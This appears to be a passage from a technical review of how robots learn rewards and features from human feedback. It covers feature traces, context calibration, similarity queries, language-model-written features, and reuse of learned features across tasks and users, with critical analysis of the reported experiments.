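*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced the feature trace, a lesson in which a person moves the robot from a place where the feature is strongest to a place where it is weakest, without letting the feature increase on the way. To teach the laptop feature, the person starts with the cup directly above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in other directions and from other heights. FERL, which Mehta and Losey compared with their own network, learns its features from these traces.

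A trace only requires people to get the order of the states right. Rating each state with a number would be more direct, but people do this unreliably, and the network would need a great many ratings.

A neural network φ learns to turn the raw state into a feature value. For two states s and s′, the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to feature values instead of rewards, gives the probability P that s has the higher value. Training minimises two losses:

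- Order loss: −ln(P) for each pair of states in the same trace, where s comes before s′.
- Equivalence loss: −ln(P) − ln(1 − P) for each pair of starting states from different traces, and for each pair of end states.

The order loss falls as the earlier state's value rises above the later one's. The equivalence loss is lowest, at 1.39, when the two values it compares are equal, and rises to 2.25 when they differ by two. Without the equivalence loss, one trace could run from 5 down to 3 and another from 2 down to 0. Both would be in the right order, but the end of the first trace, safely away from the laptop, would be rated 3, and so closer to the laptop than the start of the second, rated 2.

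Some features have no simple path from their highest value to their lowest. For these, the person can add a percentage, for example to say that a trace starts halfway up the feature's range.

In the experiments that Bobu and colleagues reported in 2022, an average trace had 31 states, which form 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 4,650. Their ten starting states form 45 pairs of equivalent states, and their ten end states form another 45. The ordered pairs would otherwise far outweigh these 90 equivalences, so the researchers entered each equivalence five times and multiplied its loss by 10, which gave the two groups roughly equal weight.

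The 4,650 pairs contain less information than 4,650 separate answers from the person would, because the 30 pairs of neighbouring states within each trace already imply the other 435. The traces also cover only ten lines through the space around the laptop, and the network has to interpolate between them, which is why the advice to vary the direction and height matters. Repeating one trace ten times would produce just as many pairs but teach the network little more than a single trace would.

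Traces have one advantage over demonstrations that the pair count doesn't reflect. A trace starts over the laptop, so it includes examples of what the person wants to avoid, which a good demonstration lacks because it never goes over the laptop.

### How good are the taught features?

Bobu and colleagues first had an expert, someone who knew how the algorithm worked, provide traces on a real seven-jointed arm. They taught six features to networks with two layers of 64 units, then compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach. Four traces were enough to closely match the true features for height above the table and distance from the laptop. The hardest feature penalised passing over either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. With ten traces, the network learned the feature's general shape but not its detail.

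Irrelevant inputs were part of the problem, as they were for the reward networks in the previous section. When the researchers cut the inputs for the two-object feature from 27 numbers to the nine that mattered, the network recovered the detail. They also found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together, so their main results use one or the other. An automatic test, which trained briefly on half the traces and checked the result on the other half, chose correctly between the two only about 85% of the time. FERL therefore still needed some help from a designer, who had to know whether a feature depended on the hand's position or its orientation.

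Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their features had much lower errors than untrained networks. The difference between their features and the expert's was not significant (p = 0.096), although Bobu and colleagues do not claim that the two were equally good. All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, had watched an instruction video and had practised on another feature. The researchers told them which features to teach. Several complained about having to drag a three-dimensional arm with a mouse.

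### Traces against demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues tested whether teaching the robot features leads to a better reward than spending the same effort on demonstrations. They compared FERL with a network trained on demonstrations by deep inverse reinforcement learning.

In the easier test, the robot lacked one feature and already had two others, one of them irrelevant. The network received the known features as well as the raw state. FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than the network's at every amount of data, up to ten expert traces or demonstrations. More demonstrations didn't reliably reduce the network's error. FERL also did better when its traces came from the 12 novices in the simulator, even though the network's demonstrations came from an expert using the real arm.

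In the harder test, the robot started with no features. FERL received traces for every feature in the true reward and a few demonstrations to set the weights.

| Features in the true reward | FERL's inputs | Network's inputs | States in FERL's data | States in the network's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations | About 370 | About 640 |
| Table, laptop | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | About 750 | About 1,280 |
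| Table, laptop, person | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | About 1,120 | About 1,920 |

*Largest budgets. The state counts use the average lengths of 31 states per trace and 64 per demonstration.*

FERL used slightly more inputs but about 40% fewer states, because a trace is roughly half as long as a demonstration. If the arm moved at the same speed for traces and demonstrations, teaching with traces also took less time.

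With expert traces, FERL's rewards were more accurate overall. When the reward depended only on height above the table, the network eventually learned a good reward, and its paths were as good as FERL's. With two or three features, it learned roughly where the laptop and the person were, but it didn't learn to trade the features off well, and its paths were worse than FERL's.

When FERL started from scratch with traces from novices, it had no reliable advantage over the network. One noisy feature had done little harm when the others were correct, but a reward built entirely from noisy features was no better than the network's. The comparison favoured the network, because all the network's data came from an expert using the real arm. Bobu and colleagues expect novices to do better when they can move a real arm by hand, but could not test this because of the pandemic.

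The true reward in every task was a weighted sum of the features that the traces taught, so FERL's linear reward had the right form from the start. The experiments also didn't include a linear learner with hand-specified features, which would have needed only the last one, two or three demonstrations in the table. The ten traces per feature replace programming the feature by hand, but programming would probably be faster for something as simple as height above a tabletop.

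To teach a feature with FERL, a person must know which feature they want to teach, where it is strongest and how to make it fall steadily. Someone who has just pushed the arm away from a laptop probably knows all three, and this is the situation the 2021 paper addresses. Someone who starts with an empty list of features has to think of each one unprompted, and the user study didn't test whether people can. It may be impossible to demonstrate a steady fall in an abstract feature such as comfort, and a strict limit can't fall steadily because it is either broken or not.

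### Features that depend on context

A correct feature may matter only some of the time. Distance from a stove, for example, matters when the stove is hot but not when it is off. A robot could learn a separate reward for each temperature, but the person prioritizes safety over speed at every temperature.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the reward fixed and change the feature. They start from base features that someone has programmed or taught. For each one, a small network takes the base feature and the full state and outputs a calibrated feature between 0 and 1. When the stove is off, the calibrated value should be the same at every distance from it. As the stove heats up, the difference between the near and far values should grow. The final reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features.

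To train these networks, the robot shows a person two states and asks which one better respects a particular feature. Suppose the feature is distance from a laptop, and the robot holds a full cup 20 centimetres away in one state and an empty cup 10 centimetres away in the other. The base feature rates the first state as safer. If the person chooses the second, the network learns that the fullness of the cup matters. The person can also call the two states equal, which teaches the network where distance stops mattering.

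The researchers simulated an arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features, and two other quantities, such as stove heat and cup fullness, supplied the context. The researchers used 100 of these contextual questions when only one feature depended on context and 300 when all three did. The robot then learned new rewards from ordinary comparisons.

The baselines were networks that first learned from comparisons based on one, 10, 25 or 50 different reward functions, to try to find features useful for all of them. They received the same 100 or 300 questions in advance. After five further comparisons, the rewards built on calibrated features ranked 75% to 86% of test pairs correctly, compared with 65% to 75% for the best baseline with several reward functions. The gap was 6 to 15 percentage points when one feature depended on context, and 4 to 9 when all three did.

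### Ten times fewer queries?

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method reaches the same accuracy with ten times fewer preference queries. That figure excludes the 100 or 300 questions asked beforehand. Suppose one learner needs 10 comparisons and the other needs 100. With 100 earlier questions each, the totals are 110 and 200, a ratio of 1.8. With 300 each, they are 310 and 400, and the ratio drops to 1.3. The tenfold saving applies to each new reward, but the saving on the first is much smaller because its total includes the earlier questions. How far later users can reuse the answers to those questions is a separate issue.

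The base features may also explain part of the gain. The calibrated networks take them as an input, but the paper doesn't state that the baselines received them too. If the baselines had only the 23 numbers of the raw state, they had to learn distance from the stove as well as the effect of heat. In the tests with one context-dependent feature, the researchers also told their method which feature it was and left the other two unchanged, so those two were exactly right before anyone answered a question. Testing a baseline that receives the base features along with the raw state would show how much of the gain comes from the contextual questions.

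The simulated answers were also very consistent. The researchers used a rationality coefficient of 20, at which a difference of 0.1 in a feature that runs from 0 to 1 produces the right answer 88% of the time.

Real people found the questions answerable. Twelve participants taught a simulated arm how far to stay from a person given a utensil's sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove given the stove's heat. They answered 100 questions per feature, which the researchers expected to take eight to ten minutes. On a scale from 4 to 28, they rated the uncalibrated feature 12.3 on average for how well it captured their preference. The average rating rose to 19.4 with 25 answers and 22.3 with 50, then barely changed with 100. Fifty answers, or about five minutes per feature, may be enough. However, the participants judged coloured maps of the learned feature and never saw a robot act on it.

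They also disagreed with one another. Seven of the 12 wanted the arm to stay further from a hotter stove, but the other five each had their own variation, which a designer who wrote one rule for everyone would have missed. One, for example, wanted more distance from a hot stove except when the robot was holding a spatula.

The person doesn't have to explain the rule, but somebody has to name the base feature, and the person has to judge it separately from everything else. The questions must also include the contexts that matter. In the simulations, the learned feature often still mattered when the stove was off, though it should not have. The researchers attribute this to random sampling. A heat setting drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly zero, so the questions would almost never include a stove that was off.

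### When people can't name the feature

People can often tell that two motions are alike without being able to list what they have in common. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability. The robot shows three trajectories, and the person picks the two that are most similar.

A network converts each trajectory into a short list of numbers, which serve as its learned features. Let d be the squared distance between two of these lists. If the person pairs A with C and leaves out B, the loss is

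max(d(A,C) − d(A,B) + α, 0) + max(d(A,C) − d(B,C) + α, 0)

Here α is a margin. Suppose α is 1 and the untrained network puts A and C 4 apart, A and B 3 apart, and B and C 6 apart. The first term is 2 and the second is 0. Training moves A and C together and A and B apart until the distance from B to each of the other two is at least 1 greater than the distance between A and C.

These answers help the network ignore irrelevant inputs. Two paths can look different even though both stay low and away from the laptop. If people keep calling such paths similar, training pushes the network to discard whatever makes them look different.

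A similarity answer has three possible outcomes, so it carries up to 1.6 bits, while an ordinary comparison carries up to one. But the person has to watch three trajectories instead of two, so the information per trajectory is about the same. Similarity answers don't show which motion is better, so the robot still needs ordinary comparisons to learn the reward.

In simulation, rewards built on features learned this way generalised better than those built on features learned without people or from comparisons about whole tasks. With real users the improvement was still significant, but much smaller. Bobu and colleagues blame this partly on the difficulty of inspecting three robot motions on a screen.

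Some users also struggled to weigh one feature against another, which is a more basic problem. In the coffee task, routes A and C both avoid the laptop, while A and B both keep the cup level. Using the totals from the first table in the introduction, the squared distance is 2.25 between A and C and 10 between A and B, so someone who weighs all three features equally would pair A with C. Someone who gives squared differences in tilt five times the weight would pair A with B, because the squared distance between A and C rises to 11.25. Similarity answers therefore depend partly on people's priorities, although they are meant to reveal only the features.

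### Features written by a language model

ALGAE, which fills gaps in a feature list with code from a language model, requires people to explain even less. They demonstrate the task, and the language model receives a short description of it, such as watering a plant. People never have to name a feature or say what the robot did wrong.

To compare a demonstration with the robot's best attempt, the language model receives both as complete lists of states. On the simulated arm, each path is 21 states of 97 numbers. Peng and colleagues reason that a language model can interpret a bad path more easily than a set of reward weights. The model names one feature at a time, so a list missing three features takes three rounds, but these rounds reuse the same demonstrations.

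A simpler approach is to ask the language model for every relevant feature in advance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' 2026 method does this before it collects comparisons. Peng and colleagues included a version of this approach as a baseline but avoid it in ALGAE because extra features give the learner more ways to explain the same few demonstrations. They scattered irrelevant objects, such as a ball, in their grid worlds so that the learner could mistakenly use them to explain the demonstrations.

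The result is a named feature with readable code, which a programmer can check much more easily than FERL's networks or SIRL's lists of numbers. But the language model can only suggest features that its general knowledge makes plausible. FLEX, which edits a feature list in response to spoken or typed complaints, gives the person more control but requires them to describe the fault in words.

Code written by a language model could also supply the base features for calibration, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest. The person would then only have to teach the robot how context changes those features.

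### Preferences along named axes

A person who can name a concern but can't demonstrate or define it could judge it instead. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show people two videos of a robot and ask which is better on each of several axes, such as speed or hygiene. One attempt at serving toast might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another picks it up successfully with the gripper's fingers. It's easy to say which attempt was more hygienic, even if it's hard to say which was better overall.

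The reward model starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, already trained on other images and text. It takes the name of an axis and the camera images as input and outputs a score for that axis. Because the names are ordinary language, answers about "fast" can also inform the score for "speed".

The method trains a policy to imitate recorded behaviour, given that behaviour's score on every axis. At run time, a person specifies the scores they want. This makes the robot easy to redirect, but the person has to choose the scores because the method never learns how much each axis matters.

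| Task | Pairs watched | Named axes | One overall preference per pair | Overall preferences, extra pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 94% | 64% | 77% |
| Serving toast | 295 | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 250 | 81% | 43% | 19% |

*Success rates on a real robot arm, with 20 trials per method and task.*

For the last column, Torne and colleagues collected enough extra pairs for the number of overall preferences to match the number of axis labels, except in the shorts task, where this would have cost too much. In the toast task, increasing the overall preferences from 295 to 1,492 raised success only from 0% to 10%, compared with 70% for the 295 pairs judged on named axes.

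Labeling a pair on named axes takes longer than giving one overall preference. The researchers found that people gave each axis label about 1.85 times as fast as an overall preference, because they watched the videos once and answered several questions. At five labels per pair, each pair would take about 2.7 times as long as it would with a single overall preference. The learner with extra pairs therefore used more human time than the one with named axes and still did worse.

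The average advantage of 38 percentage points over the next best method, which copied demonstrations and successful attempts, is partly due to the cube task. That task tests whether a user can redirect the robot to a particular bowl, which a single overall score can't express. Without it, the gap is still about 33 points. In a simulated task of sorting two objects, named axes reached 84% success and overall preferences with the same number of labels reached 79%, a difference well within the uncertainty.

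Annotators also had less freedom than the word "freeform" suggests. In three of the four real tasks, the researchers chose the axes. In the toast task, annotators wrote their own and produced 41 labels, which were reduced to five axes for policy training. Choosing those five is a form of feature design, although it happens after the feedback and requires no code.

### Do reason tags help?

Reason tags are a lighter version of the same idea, in which a person makes one overall choice and then ticks the reasons for it on a fixed list. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 such answers about a simulated off-road robot, with tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". They trained a network to predict both the choice and the tags, then added its reward to an existing task reward with a weight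 of 0.1 or 0.2.

They also tried regularisation, which penalises the network for large rewards and for rewards that change abruptly from one step to the next. This requires no additional input from the person.

| Training | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Judges' rating, weight 0.1 | Judges' rating, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| With tags | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
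| With regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

*The judges' rating is how often three people chose that policy's behaviour in blind comparisons.*

Regularisation without tags did at least as well on all four measures as tags without regularisation, though tags did improve on choices alone, especially in the judges' ratings. Adding tags to regularisation raised success at one weight and lowered it at the other. It also kept the robot slightly further from obstacles, but this difference exceeded the variation between runs only at the weight of 0.2. Comparing tags only with choices alone would therefore overstate their value, because a better training procedure gives the same improvement without them.

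Reasons made a much larger difference in ReCouPLe's cube tasks, where colour and size always went together, so no number of comparisons could separate them. Nayak and colleagues gave their network designed inputs, such as distance to the goal and to the nearest obstacle, so it had less to disentangle. Their tags also train only a second output of the network, while ReCouPLe uses each reason to limit which part of a trajectory can explain the choice.

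## Reusing learned features across tasks and people

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues asked 100 or 300 questions before their robot could learn new rewards from a few comparisons. That is a lot to ask of one user, but less of a burden if the robot can reuse the answers for later users and tasks.

Other methods are designed mainly for this kind of reuse. They train a large shared model on feedback from many tasks or people, or on general data such as captioned pictures, and then adjust a small part of it for each new case, such as 32 weights on features the network has already learned. Because a learner needs more feedback when it has more weights to fit, each new person should have fewer questions to answer. The result resembles a linear reward on hand-specified features, except that the network learned the features from data.

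### When sharing pays for itself

In a hypothetical example, learning the shared features takes 300 comparisons, and each user then answers 10 more. Training a separate network for each user instead takes 100 comparisons per user.

| Users | Total with shared features | Total from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 100 |
| 3 | 330 | 300 |
| 4 | 340 | 400 |
| 20 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 1,300 | 10,000 |

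Sharing saves feedback once the number of users exceeds the amount of shared feedback divided by the amount saved per user. Here that is 300/90, or about 3.3, so sharing saves feedback with four or more users.

If each user had to answer 50 comparisons instead of 10, sharing features would reduce the total number of comparisons only from the seventh user onward. If half the users found that the shared features didn't work for them and started again from scratch, the average would rise to 60 comparisons per user, and sharing would reduce the total only from the eighth user onward.

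### Learning a new task from ten old ones

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, tried this with Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens drawers, closes windows and pushes blocks. They trained a reward network on comparisons from ten tasks, then tested it on six others. Their training method, model-agnostic meta-learning, looks for starting weights θ that minimise

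sum over old tasks of loss(θ − α · gradient of that task's loss at θ)

where α is a step size. Ordinary pretraining would minimise the loss at θ itself, which produces a compromise between the ten tasks. Meta-learning measures the loss after a training step on each task, so it favours weights that a few comparisons can quickly turn into a good reward for one task.

On a new task, the teacher answers questions in rounds. After each round, the program resets to the pretrained weights and fits them to all the answers so far. A version that continued from its latest weights generally did better than PEBBLE, but not as well as the full method.

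The researchers gave their method a twentieth of the largest budget that PEBBLE had used on each task, so 50,000 comparisons would become 2,500. The robot's success rate was still near 100% on almost all the tasks. On three of them, half this budget worked nearly as well.

A program generated the pretraining comparisons from the known rewards of the ten old tasks. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that teams with trained policies but no written rewards could instead have the program label, for each old task, the behaviour of the policy trained on that task as better than the behaviour of the other policies.

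In tests with real people, questions chosen because the networks disagreed about them often showed two clips that looked identical, so the researchers let people skip questions and chose more of the questions at random. PEBBLE could not learn to close a window from people's answers. People found the pretrained method's questions easier to answer, probably because the pretrained reward steers the arm towards objects, which makes the clips easier to tell apart.

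When policies trained in simulation were run on a real arm, the pretrained method missed two reaching targets by about 6 centimetres each, compared with 10 and 13 for PEBBLE. When pushing a block, it missed by 19 and 6 centimetres, compared with 28 and 17 for PEBBLE. No person answered questions in this test, so it shows only that the learned behaviour transferred to real hardware.

### A new style for a task the robot already knows

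Sometimes a robot can already do a task and the user only wants it done differently. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that can close a drawer and a user who wants it to approach from the right. When they retrained the whole reward network on 200 comparisons about the approach, the robot learned to avoid the left side but could push the table instead of closing the drawer.

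FLoRA freezes the original network and adds a small correction to each layer:

new layer = original layer + B·A

In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, matrix A condenses the inputs into 16 numbers, and matrix B turns those into adjustments to the outputs. The two matrices contain 8,192 weights, an eighth of the 65,536 in the original layer. B starts at zero, so the reward doesn't change until the person gives feedback.

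Marta and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, each with two amounts of feedback, which ranged from 20 to 400 comparisons. A program answered the questions and made mistakes about 10% of the time. In all 12 cases, the robot did better at the original task with FLoRA's small correction than with full retraining. It also matched the new style better in eight of them. Full retraining sometimes matched the style better with the smaller amount of feedback, for example with 20 comparisons for a running robot or 200 for the drawer task.

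They also taught Spot, a four-legged robot, to stay on one side of the person it was following. Over 20 trials, Spot completed the original task 65% of the time with FLoRA and 10% with full retraining. With SURF, which augments the new comparisons, Spot completed it 75% of the time but nearly collided with something in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for FLoRA.

### No labels for the new task

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and needs no human feedback on the new task. People first compare 100 pairs of trajectories on each of a few related tasks, usually two or three. A network learns to represent how the trajectories in each pair differ, for instance that one approached the object more directly. When the robot practises the new task, the program matches new pairs of trajectories with old pairs that differ in a similar way, and copies people's answers from the old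 pairs.

Suppose a new pair matches three old ones with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and people preferred the first trajectory in the first two pairs and the second trajectory in the third. The program labels the first trajectory as better, with a confidence of 0.8. It then reduces that confidence if the new pair looks unlike anything in the old data:

confidence × exp(−reconstruction error / average error on old pairs)

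The reconstruction error measures how badly the network reproduces the pair from its compressed representation. The label's weight in training falls to 0.29 if this error is average and to 0.04 if it is three times the average.

Across eight simulated tasks, robots trained this way matched or outperformed robots trained on correct labels for the new task. Switching to a different type of robot lowered performance by only 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real arm, the method stacked cubes in seven of ten attempts and completed a pick-and-place task in six of ten. An earlier method that also copies labels but matches the raw trajectories succeeded in two attempts at stacking and one at pick-and-place.

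Few-shot preference learning did poorly in the same simulations, even though it received 100 human answers about the new task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having too little data from earlier tasks. They supplied 100 answers for each of three tasks, whereas the original experiments used roughly 10,000 across ten. If people had to supply those 10,000 answers, and each new task then took 500 instead of 10,000, the method would need fewer answers in total from the second new task onward.

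| Method | Shared feedback | Labels for the new case | How close the new case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot preference learning | About 10,000 scripted labels on ten tasks | A twentieth of PEBBLE's budget | Different tasks for the same arm |
| FLoRA | A trained reward for the same task | 20 to 400 | Same task in a new style |
| PrefO2O | 100 human labels on each of one to three tasks | None | Related task, sometimes with a different robot |

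PrefO2O uses no labels from the new task, so although it can transfer a general preference for direct, smooth movement, it can't distinguish two tasks that look the same and differ only in what the person wants. If the robot could put a cube in either of two bowls, for example, someone would still have to tell it which bowl to use.

### A short list of weights for each person

People can share features too. Barreto and colleagues, whose error bound for groups of raters came up earlier, also built a reward model for individuals:

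R(person, response) = w(person) · φ(response)

The network φ is the same for everyone, and each person has their own weight vector w. During training, each answer is labeled with the person who gave it, and the program learns φ and all the weight vectors together. For a new user, it freezes φ and fits only w.

The researchers tested this on written responses from language models. Each simulated user liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its proportion of adverbs, so 8,192 different users were possible. The network learned 32 features from the answers of 60 simulated raters, without receiving the 13 properties directly. The researchers then tested it on 500 new users.

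| Answers from the new user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single reward for everyone predicted 62.6% of these users' choices. The personal reward did worse than this after five answers and clearly better after ten, so a product could use the general reward for the first few questions and then switch. Going from 30 to 90 answers seems to add little, although the accuracy after 30 is uncertain (99% interval of about 69% to 84%).

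A simpler approach refits the last layer of the ordinary 1,024-feature reward model for each user. With ten answers, this reached 62.9%, almost the same as no personalisation. The number of weights may not fully explain this result, since ten answers are too few to determine even 32 weights. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model adapted poorly because it learned its features without knowing who gave each answer. If half the raters like long responses and half dislike them, their answers cancel out, and training does little to make the model represent length. The researchers' own method still adapted well from 30 answers when it had 128 weights per user, which supports this explanation. But no experiment varied the number of weights and the source of the features separately, so both may contribute.

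The number of weights probably did matter for another alternative, which fitted small networks on top of a frozen language model. With ten answers, the three-layer network scored 55.4% and the five-layer network 52.4%. With 100 answers, they scored only 57.1% and 56.2%.

Learning the shared features took far more feedback than any one user gave. Training used 192,000 simulated answers (6,000 updates with 32 answers each), or about 3,200 per rater. If a separate model for each person needed 1,000 answers and the shared version needed 30 per person, sharing would reduce the total feedback only with at least 198 users, which is few for a popular chatbot but very many for a household robot.

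The simulated users also had unusually simple preferences, each an exact weighted sum of 13 properties. In a more realistic test, the researchers replaced these users with eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on human preferences. After 50 answers from a new reward model, the shared features matched or beat the two simpler methods in most cases.

### Letting a pretrained model answer the easy questions

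General data can replace some of the human feedback. A vision-language model trained on captioned pictures can estimate how well an image matches a description such as "open the door". A program can add up these scores over each of two segments and label the one with the higher total as better, without asking anybody. These labels are unreliable, however, and in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), robots trained directly on such scores failed at all the tasks tested.

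Their method, ROVED, sends only the doubtful comparisons to an oracle, which could be a person or a more expensive model. It checks each cheap label against the current reward network:

- If the network broadly agrees, the program keeps the label.
- If the network gives the label a probability below 0.1%, the program reverses it.
- If the probability is in between, the program may ask the oracle, up to 32 times in every 3,000 steps of practice.

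The oracle's answers train both the reward network and a small set of layers on top of the vision-language model, so that model's labels improve over time. The oracle first answers 250 questions to give both models a reasonable start. The filter can't catch cases where both models make the same mistake, because it never sends those questions to the oracle.

Ghosh and colleagues compared ROVED with PEBBLE on eight Meta-World tasks. They first found the smallest number of oracle queries with which PEBBLE succeeded more than half the time. ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many queries on most tasks, and with a fifth as many on opening a drawer.

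The adjusted vision-language model also helped with related tasks. After learning to open a door, the robot needed fewer queries to learn to open a drawer, and learning to close a window likewise helped it learn to open one. In the best case, it needed 2,500 queries instead of 25,000, a saving of 90%. That is half as many queries as an 80% saving would leave, but the comparison appears to leave out the queries spent on the first task.

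Even 2,500 answers would take a person two to three and a half hours at the speed of the contractors in the 2017 experiments. When Ghosh and colleagues also tried a large vision-language model as the oracle, ROVED halved the number of queries without worsening the robot's performance. This saves money and computing time but no human effort.

### Reward models that need no task-specific labels

By late 2026, researchers had built many reward models that can score a robot on a new task from a video and a written instruction. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that use large pretrained models to help judge robot behaviour.

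*RoboReward* (2026) describes a reward model with 8 billion parameters that grades each completed attempt from 1 to 5. On a benchmark of real robot videos checked by people, it was more accurate overall than the other 21 models, some of them much larger. The larger general-purpose models did well with some robots and scenes but poorly with others. More accurate grades led to better robot behaviour in simulation and on real hardware.

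Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ones ranked completed attempts well enough to choose the better attempt or to remove failures from a training set. A team can therefore do both without collecting any labels for the task.

The models were less reliable at scoring each moment of an attempt. If a robot puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off, the reward should fall, but the scores tended to follow elapsed time rather than the state of the task. Many models learn from successful demonstrations, where later frames are nearly always closer to the goal, so a score that rises with time does well on them. Some newer training methods repeat or reverse parts of the video to teach the model that progress can stop or go backwards. *RoboReward*'s model was good at filtering completed attempts but the worst at detecting setbacks.

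None of the models' outputs showed when the camera angle hid the relevant part of the scene. This is a minor problem if a person checks the results, but a serious one if a robot trains on the scores for millions of steps. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a fixed learned reward made the robot succeed more often but also pick up the wrong object more often.

These models also evaluate whether the robot followed the instruction. An instruction to carry a cup to the table doesn't specify how far to stay from the laptop, so the robot would still need feedback or a more detailed instruction to learn that preference.

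### When the shared features leave something out

Reuse fails when a new preference depends on something the shared features don't encode. Suppose 13 properties vary independently, each following a bell curve, and the features capture 12 of them. Perfect weights on those 12 would predict about 91% of the choices of someone who cares equally about all 13. They would do no better than chance, 50%, for someone who cares only about the missing property, however many questions that person answered. An average over many users could easily hide such a failure, so each user needs a few held-out questions.

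Barreto and colleagues' ordinary reward model is the clearest measured case of reused features helping little, since refitting its 1,024 features to each user improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Their better features lost accuracy when the new users' tastes followed a different distribution from the raters', though the single reward for everyone lost much more.

Shared training can also teach a robot behavior that doesn't suit the new task. In Hejna and Sadigh's tests with people, PEBBLE failed on the window task but made real progress on closing a door. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, but the pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better than adaptation when a new task is very different from the old ones.

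In the PrefO2O experiments, the choice of old task made a noticeable difference when the robot could learn from only one. The method's safeguards against unfamiliar pairs mattered little for closing a drawer but more for stacking cubes, because the old tasks included lifting and placing objects but not precise stacking. The safeguards can only make the program rely less on doubtful labels. Wang and colleagues say that transfer remains an open problem when the new task depends on a kind of behaviour that none of the old tasks included.

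The usual remedy is to let more of the shared network change. Marta and colleagues warn that a small correction like FLoRA's may not be enough if the reward has to change substantially. Retraining the whole network removes that restriction, but it again requires a lot of feedback, and in their experiments it also made the robot worse at what it could already do.
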